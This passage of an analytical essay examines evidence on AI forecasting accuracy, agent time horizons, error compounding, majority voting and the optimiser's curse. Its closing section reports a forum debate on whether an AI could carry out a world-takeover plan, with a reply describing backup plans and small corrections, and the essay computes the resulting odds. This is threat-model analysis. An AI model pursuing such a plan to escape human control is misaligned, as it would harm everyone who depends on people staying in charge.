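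Forecasters on these questions also see a recent market price before they answer. The institute's own simple models scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price unchanged would have scored about 71. A planner's questions rarely have a market price, so a good score here may be little evidence of how well a forecaster would answer them. Wang's agents could not open prediction-market sites, yet the best of them matched market prices on 54 questions. That is better evidence of independent skill, though from a small sample of past events.

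Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and update are more accurate. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

### Metaculus's professionals

Metaculus makes a cleaner comparison, because its professional forecasters and the AI "bots" answer the same questions at the same time. Ten professionals form one team. The ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions form the other, and they can't see the professionals' forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

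100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

for the answer that turned out to be right. If the bots gave it 50% and the professionals 60%, the bots score −18.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
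| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 |

The latest result comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December. Its interval is calculated from the published p-value of 0.935. The professionals have finished ahead in all six seasons, but their margins in the last two were far too small to rule out luck.

Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions in the spring, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot that season, while only four did in the summer. Combining more bots doesn't necessarily help, as a team of all 274 bots in the summer scored −12.08.

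Since professional forecasters also use AI for research, these results don't show how the bots compare with unaided people.

### What winning the Metaculus Cup shows

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal contest open to people and bots. AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. According to the Hindustan Times, the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

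One win is weak evidence because luck decides many close contests. Suppose 20 AIs and 80 people enter, all equally skilled. An AI would win one season in five on average. The chance that AIs would take at least three of the top five places is about 5%, so the overall result is some evidence that good AIs are better than typical entrants. However, those entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. The contest also rewards being close to the right answer for as long as possible, which favours a program that can check every question every day.

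Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, calls such tournament successes "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". The comparison with professionals therefore better shows how AI measures up to the best people.

Trading profits are even weaker evidence. FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, made 6% in about three months on a $100,000 portfolio at the prediction market Kalshi. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, which is equivalent to almost 16 doublings. If a million people each bet everything on each of 16 fair coin tosses, about 15 would win them all, and only the winners would make the news. Skill would more likely explain a long series of small, profitable trades, but the total doesn't show whether the trader made the money that way. Profits can also come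 from reacting to news faster than others, which is little evidence of an ability to forecast far ahead.

### Leaked answers in back-tests

Developers don't want to wait months for each result, so they often run *back-tests*, in which a system forecasts past events as if they had not yet happened. A 2026 conference paper by Daniel Paleka and colleagues examines the pitfalls of evaluating AI forecasters. A central one is that answers can leak to the system. A model may have learned the outcome in training, and telling it to pretend otherwise doesn't work well. A search may also return a page that someone updated after the event.

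The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. If a back-test in 2026 includes the question "Will this bridge collapse by 2030?" and the answer is already known, it must be yes, because a no can't be confirmed before the deadline.

Murphy used models trained before the events, filtered searches by date and had a second model check the results. The second model flagged later information in 1.5% of the search results that remained after filtering. If a system reads 50 results per question and leaks are independent, 53% of questions will have at least one leak. Many of these leaks may not reveal the answer, but a low leak rate per page doesn't make a back-test safe. Wang's reviewing model withheld 16% of about 300,000 web pages, including any whose date was unclear.

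*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one early claim of superhuman accuracy was based on a back-test of 177 questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952 for a human crowd. The result was not replicated on a different set of questions. The ForecastBench and Metaculus comparisons avoid the weakness of back-testing because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due.

### Forecasts for years ahead

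People differ greatly in how far ahead they can forecast. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Being better than an average person at long-range forecasting is therefore a much lower standard than being better than the best forecasters.

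Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still have an edge over AI on forecasts for several years ahead, according to the Hindustan Times. The article adds that good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a rigorous test. The contests can't settle the question, because a Metaculus Cup lasts four months and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted in April 2026 that the questions resolved so far were mostly the shortest-term ones.

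No good evidence yet supports or contradicts the claim that people forecast better than AIs at long range. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts from 2022 on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate, but no AI took part. A contest announced in Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* (2026) will let AIs compete on questions that resolve by the end of 2027, but it will cover only about a year.

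Progress in AI may be an exception to the good short-range record. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Repeated errors in the same direction are a reason not to assume that accuracy on elections and prices carries over to every subject. However, one in 20 events that a calibrated forecaster rates at 5% should happen, and these misses may share a single cause.

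### Conditional and causal forecasts

A planner needs to know how likely an outcome is *if it takes a particular action*, but most contest questions are only about how likely the outcome is. A *conditional forecast* is closer to what a planner needs because it gives the probability of an outcome if some other event happens, while a *causal forecast* gives the probability if someone makes that event happen.

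The difference matters whenever something else influences both events. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before an election:

| Economy before the election | Chance that the opposition wins | Chance of a recession next year, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 60% |
| Strong | 40% | 10% |

The correct conditional forecast of a recession is 43% if the opposition wins and 23% if it loses. The forecasts differ because the opposition wins more often when the economy is already weak. The election result itself has no effect on the risk, though a voter might conclude from the forecasts that electing the opposition nearly doubles it.

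To find the effect of an action a, a forecaster can make a separate forecast for each state z of the economy and weight it by how likely that state is:

P(outcome if we choose a) = Σ P(outcome | a, z) · P(z)

This gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35% whoever wins. The method works only if z includes everything that influences both the action and the outcome, and nobody can be sure of that in a real election. Ten yes-or-no factors also require 1,024 forecasts for each action. A human superforecast can cost more than $10,000, so the full set would cost over $10 million. An AI could make the same forecasts for a few dollars each, or a few thousand dollars in total. At least one company is already trying something similar, though Astral Codex Ten reports no known studies of how well it works.

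The few tests of AI on conditional questions are less encouraging than the contests. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found around late 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. A year later, experts at the institute thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions but expected gradual improvement. They would not guess whether AI was better than an average smart person. Progress is hard to measure because a forecast of what an action would lead to is never scored if nobody takes the action.

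Forecasts of related events can also contradict each other. If a system gives a 60% chance that a project will finish on time and a 55% chance that it will finish late, the planner's decision may depend on which forecast it uses. Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to revise a set of related forecasts together, using the reasoning behind them. This reduced three measures of inconsistency by 82–90% and the Brier score by 9.3%. Forcing the probabilities to agree without using the reasoning removed all the contradictions but reduced the Brier score by only 2.8%.

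The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to test causal forecasts. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to find that decision's true effect. The game is much simpler than real politics, where people may also change their plans when they hear a forecast. But it should give a first indication of how much less accurate an AI is at predicting what an action will cause than at predicting what will happen.

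## Whether good predictions make long plans reliable

A long plan can fail even if the planner predicts each step well. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 99% chance of completing 1,000 steps, each step must succeed about 99.999% of the time.

Small gains in accuracy per step therefore matter a great deal. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for the number of steps H that a system can complete with probability s, if each step succeeds with probability p:

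H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

| Success per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Raising single-step accuracy by just 0.9 percentage points, from 99% to 99.9%, makes the achievable task ten times as long. The formula assumes that steps fail independently, the failure rate stays constant, and one failure ruins the task.

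### A half-life for AI agents

METR, a non-profit, measures how long people take to do tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's *50% time horizon* is how long people take to do tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts.

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. Its success rate would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer, with a half-life equal to its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling a task's length would square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

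Under this *constant-hazard model*, the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which fits the model fairly well. Claude Opus 4.5 fits it badly. On its original set of tasks, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, which implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes.

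In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant hazard. He now favours a curve with an extra parameter k:

success rate = exp(−(t/c)ᵏ)

Here t is the length of the task and c sets the scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The fitted values of k are around 0.6 for AI systems and 0.37 for people. The table applies each value to Opus 4.5's 50% horizon.

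| Value of k | Implied 80% horizon | Implied 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 93 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 0.6 (typical AI) | 44 minutes | 15 seconds |
| 0.37 (people) | 14 minutes | 0.2 seconds |

The actual value, 27 minutes, lies between the last two rows. Ord found this puzzling because a direct fit gave Opus 4.5 the usual AI value, and he suspects noise in the data. The last column shows that estimates for high reliability are very uncertain. A curve that fits slightly better than Ord's preferred one gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. The 50% horizon is therefore almost no guide for work that needs 99% reliability.

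People's success rates also fall as tasks get longer, but more slowly. On METR's tasks, people succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. A constant hazard would give only 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's 2025 paper gives 6.25%, which is the correct figure for six hours.) People may be better at repairing earlier mistakes. Ord notes that mixing people of different abilities could also produce this pattern, even if each person had a constant hazard.

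### Whether the risk falls during a task

Mixing tasks has the same effect as mixing people. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but its half-life is 1 hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the rest. It completes 73% of one-hour tasks. If the same constant hazard applied to all tasks, it would complete 28% of four-hour tasks, but it completes 45% because it still does well on the easier half. The hazard estimated from all the tasks together therefore falls over time, even though the hazard on each task is constant.

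Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual horizon curves can't even rule out a hazard that rises during a task. Running the same task twice gives more information. With a constant hazard, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is exactly as likely as succeeding once at a similar two-hour task (58% for both in the example above). If double successes at the one-hour task are more common than single successes at the two-hour task, the hazard rises during the task.

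When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the original set of tasks, the five strongest models showed evidence of a rising hazard. In a larger set, that evidence disappeared when Zhao separated tasks with measured human times from those with estimated times. The test assumes that repeated runs are independent and that difficulty has the same distribution at every length, and the data can't confirm either assumption. Even if the hazard does rise, the reason may be that a task's difficulty grows faster than the time a person needs for it, rather than that agents accumulate errors. Researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to separate these explanations.

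### METR's latest horizons

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (confidence interval 5 to 66 hours). METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

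There are too few tasks that the best systems fail. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original horizon estimates took people eight hours or less. By then, METR (2026) had expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. With still so few long tasks, a handful of successes or failures can move an estimate by hours.

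The same proportional increase in the time tasks take humans also doesn't represent the same amount of progress at every length. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

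METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The results were weaker where success depends on judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the AI systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

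*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November essay, argues that ordinary work shows a similar gap. The length of task that AI could complete with 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. Five months at one company is a short record, but real research resembles the work in a long plan more than a benchmark does.

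### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha's team tested whether language models can carry out a long task when they don't have to plan it. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best performer among models that answered without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

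Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a history with a chosen share of errors. When the history was entirely correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. They suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more.

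Making the models larger did not remove self-conditioning, but models trained to reason before answering were as accurate after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Deleting the earlier turns reduced self-conditioning in models that did not reason.

In another test, the models had to add up a long list of numbers in one turn. This table shows the longest list that each could add correctly at least 80% of the time.

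| Model (2025) | Steps |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors are independent, GPT-5's result implies about one mistake in 10,000 steps. Adding numbers is much simpler than most real work, so this result is closer to an upper limit on what those models could do than to their typical performance.

### A million steps by voting

A system can also reduce errors by doing each step several times and taking a majority vote. Suppose three voters each have an independent 10% chance of choosing the wrong one of two answers. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them err (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027) or all three do (0.1³ = 0.001), for a total probability of 2.8%. Over 100 steps, voting raises the chance of getting every step right from 1 in 38,000 to about 6%.

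MAKER, a system from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, uses a more efficient rule. It keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, show that if each vote is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, then

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

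If each vote is right with probability p = 0.9, each extra vote of lead divides the odds of a wrong decision by nine. A lead of eight, which takes about ten votes per step on average, gives a 98% chance of completing a million steps without an error. A task nine times as long needs only one more vote of lead for the same reliability.

MAKER was tested on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. In each call, a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, received the strategy, the previous move and the current arrangement of disks, and returned one move and the new arrangement. MAKER made every move correctly when an answer needed a lead of three votes to be accepted.

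Sinha's team, by contrast, found that majority voting made little difference to how many steps a model could complete in one turn. One likely reason is that they applied the vote to answers for the whole task, while MAKER votes on each step before starting the next. MAKER also avoids self-conditioning, because no model call includes the record of earlier mistakes.

Voting works only if the voters' errors are largely independent. Suppose half of the 10% error comes from questions that mislead all three voters at once. The majority is then wrong 5.8% of the time, and adding voters cannot bring this below 5%. In two trial runs on 10,000 Hanoi moves, GPT-4.1-mini got no move wrong both times. But during the full task, errors recurred on some moves far more often than chance would explain, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. MAKER reduced such errors by discarding answers that were too long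 or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

A program must also be able to check whether two answers agree, so each step has to be small. If one call had to make 1,000 moves with a 1% error rate per move, few calls would get the whole sequence right, and the formulas in Meyerson's paper imply that the whole task would require more than 10,000 times as much computation. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task themselves, and they acknowledge that an ordinary program can also solve the puzzle. The experiment therefore shows that unreliable model calls can together carry out a known plan reliably. A company choosing whom to hire, however, has no exact answers to compare, and ten copies of one model may all misjudge the same candidate.

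### Long tasks in business and research

Business simulations are a harder test because early decisions affect later ones and nobody supplies the right strategy. In Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson introduced in 2025, an AI agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried it finished with $844. But Claude's worst run ended below $500, and every model had runs that went badly wrong, for example after it misread a delivery date. So an agent can beat a person on average and still be unreliable. The comparison is limited, though, because one person is a very weak baseline and these models are now old.

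CEO-Bench, a 2026 simulation, has so far provided better evidence about prediction than about management. Wang and colleagues' text-based world model, which lists the effect of each action in turn, predicted the results of ten business actions 9.3% more accurately than the best competing method that worked from the raw history. The researchers also planted a false fact in the model's description of the present. A model that predicted one step at a time carried the error forward, but the error's effect faded when a model worked through all the actions in a single pass.

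METR has compared AI agents with people on a longer research task, which was to shorten the training of a small language model after volunteers had already made that training 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent is the better choice, and above it a person is. People needed roughly $2,500 for each further 1% improvement, though METR considers this figure very uncertain. Six AI models could spend up to $10,000 per run. The best two, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, achieved about 1.5% and 1%, and the estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. At least on this task, people can keep improving the result beyond the point where spending more on an agent stops helping.

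### The optimiser's curse

A planner also has to choose which plan to carry out, and picking the one with the highest estimate favours plans that the planner overrates. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally good plans, the chosen plan's estimate is about 3.2 standard deviations too high on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimiser's curse* in 2006.

The overestimate grows with the number of plans, from about 1.5 standard deviations for ten plans to 4.9 for a million. Sometimes it leads only to disappointment. If the plans' true values vary as much as the estimates err, for example, the best-looking of 1,000 plans appears to be 4.6 standard deviations above average but is actually about 2.3 above, and it is still the best choice available.

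The optimizer's curse is worse when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose 500 familiar plans are each worth 1, estimated with a standard error of 0.1, and 500 untried plans are each worth 0, estimated with a standard error of 2. The best familiar plan will look worth about 1.3 and the best untried one about 6, so the planner will choose an untried plan worth 0.

Pessimism is one remedy. If the planner subtracts three standard deviations from each estimate, the best familiar plan scores about 1 and the best untried one about 0.1. In 2020, Tianhe Yu and colleagues used this kind of penalty to train simulated robots from recordings. On most sets of recordings, these robots did better than robots trained by a similar method without the penalty. But a pessimistic planner also rejects new plans that would have worked.

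An *ensemble* averages the estimates of several models. With five models whose errors are independent, the overestimate in the first example falls from 3.2 standard deviations to 1.4. A planner can also penalize estimates on which the models disagree. But models trained on the same data may make the same mistake, and neither averaging nor measuring disagreement would reveal it.

A planner can also use one model to choose a plan and another to estimate the value of that plan. If the second model's errors are independent of the first's, its estimate for the chosen plan has no upward bias. Hado van Hasselt, Arthur Guez and David Silver partly separated these two steps in a program that learned Atari games. The program's median score over 49 games rose from 93% to 115% of a human tester's.

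Earlier sections described two remedies. Limiting the search to movements like those in the recordings more than doubled the two-level planner's success on its longest tasks. Checking against reality also helped. When the simulated shop started from real observations, plans made in it worked almost as well as those made on the real site.

### The argument for superhuman reliability

The argument that better prediction would make AI more reliable than people over long plans has four premises:

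1. The AI predicts the results of its actions better than people do.
2. Its errors stay small over the whole length of the plan.
3. Its search doesn't favour plans that the model wrongly rates highly.
4. The world allows it to notice and correct its mistakes in time.

Premise 1 holds in some fields, such as board games, and may come to hold more widely. The best AI systems roughly match superforecasters at predicting human affairs a few months ahead. They seem weaker at conditional forecasts, which are closer to what a planner needs. Nobody has tested them properly over several years.

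Whether good predictions make long plans reliable (premise 2) depends on the kind of plan. Under the simulation lemma, the error in total reward can grow with the square of the planning horizon, but voting can nearly eliminate errors when the steps are small and have definite answers, as in MAKER. For open-ended work, METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete are long and growing, but nobody knows the lengths at a 99% success rate well enough to say whether AI is more reliable than people at this work.

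Premise 3 doesn't follow from the first two, as the attacks on KataGo showed, and a planner's own search can find its model's errors without an attacker. People also overrate their favourite plans, so the AI only has to overrate its plans less than they do. But a committee that compares five plans overrates the winner by about 1.2 standard deviations of its estimation error, and an AI that compares a million overrates it by 4.9. The AI's estimates would have to be about four times as accurate to keep its overestimate as small as the committee's, although comparing more plans also gives it more good ones to choose from.

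Premise 4 can partly make up for failures of the others. Suppose 1% of steps go wrong, but the planner notices and repairs 99% of those failures. Then only one step in 10,000 does lasting damage, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 99%. Premise 4 largely holds for a software team, which can test its code and restore an earlier version. It fails for a plan whose crucial step happens only once, or whose results take ten years to appear.

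### Could a large plan work the first time?

People on an online forum have debated whether an AI could carry out a very large plan, such as taking over the world, without trial and error. One writer argued that this would require simulating the physical world both accurately and quickly. Many of the problems involved are too hard to solve exactly, so an AI would have to approximate, as engineers do. The writer's example was a tool that cuts a three-hour circuit calculation to three seconds with 94% accuracy. It is very useful for trying out designs, but an engineer would still run the full calculation before manufacturing anything. The writer expects AI to find astonishingly good approximate solutions but still need real experiments.

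Another participant replied that taking over the world doesn't require solving every hard problem. An AI could recognise most unpredictable situations, avoid relying on them, make small corrections and keep several backup plans. Even 94% success on individual problems might then give a higher chance of success overall. According to a further comment, the original argument was meant only to refute the idea that perfect simulation could replace trial and error, and it succeeded.

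Both sides are right about different kinds of plan. A plan of 50 steps that each work 94% of the time has less than a 5% chance of success. With one equally reliable backup for each step, the chance rises to about 84%, and with two, to about 99%. These figures hold only if the AI notices each failure, the backup is still possible afterwards, and the backups don't fail for the same reason as the original. These conditions usually hold for a delivery company when a road closes. They are less likely to hold for a plan that other people would try to stop, because the first failed attempt may warn them about the rest.
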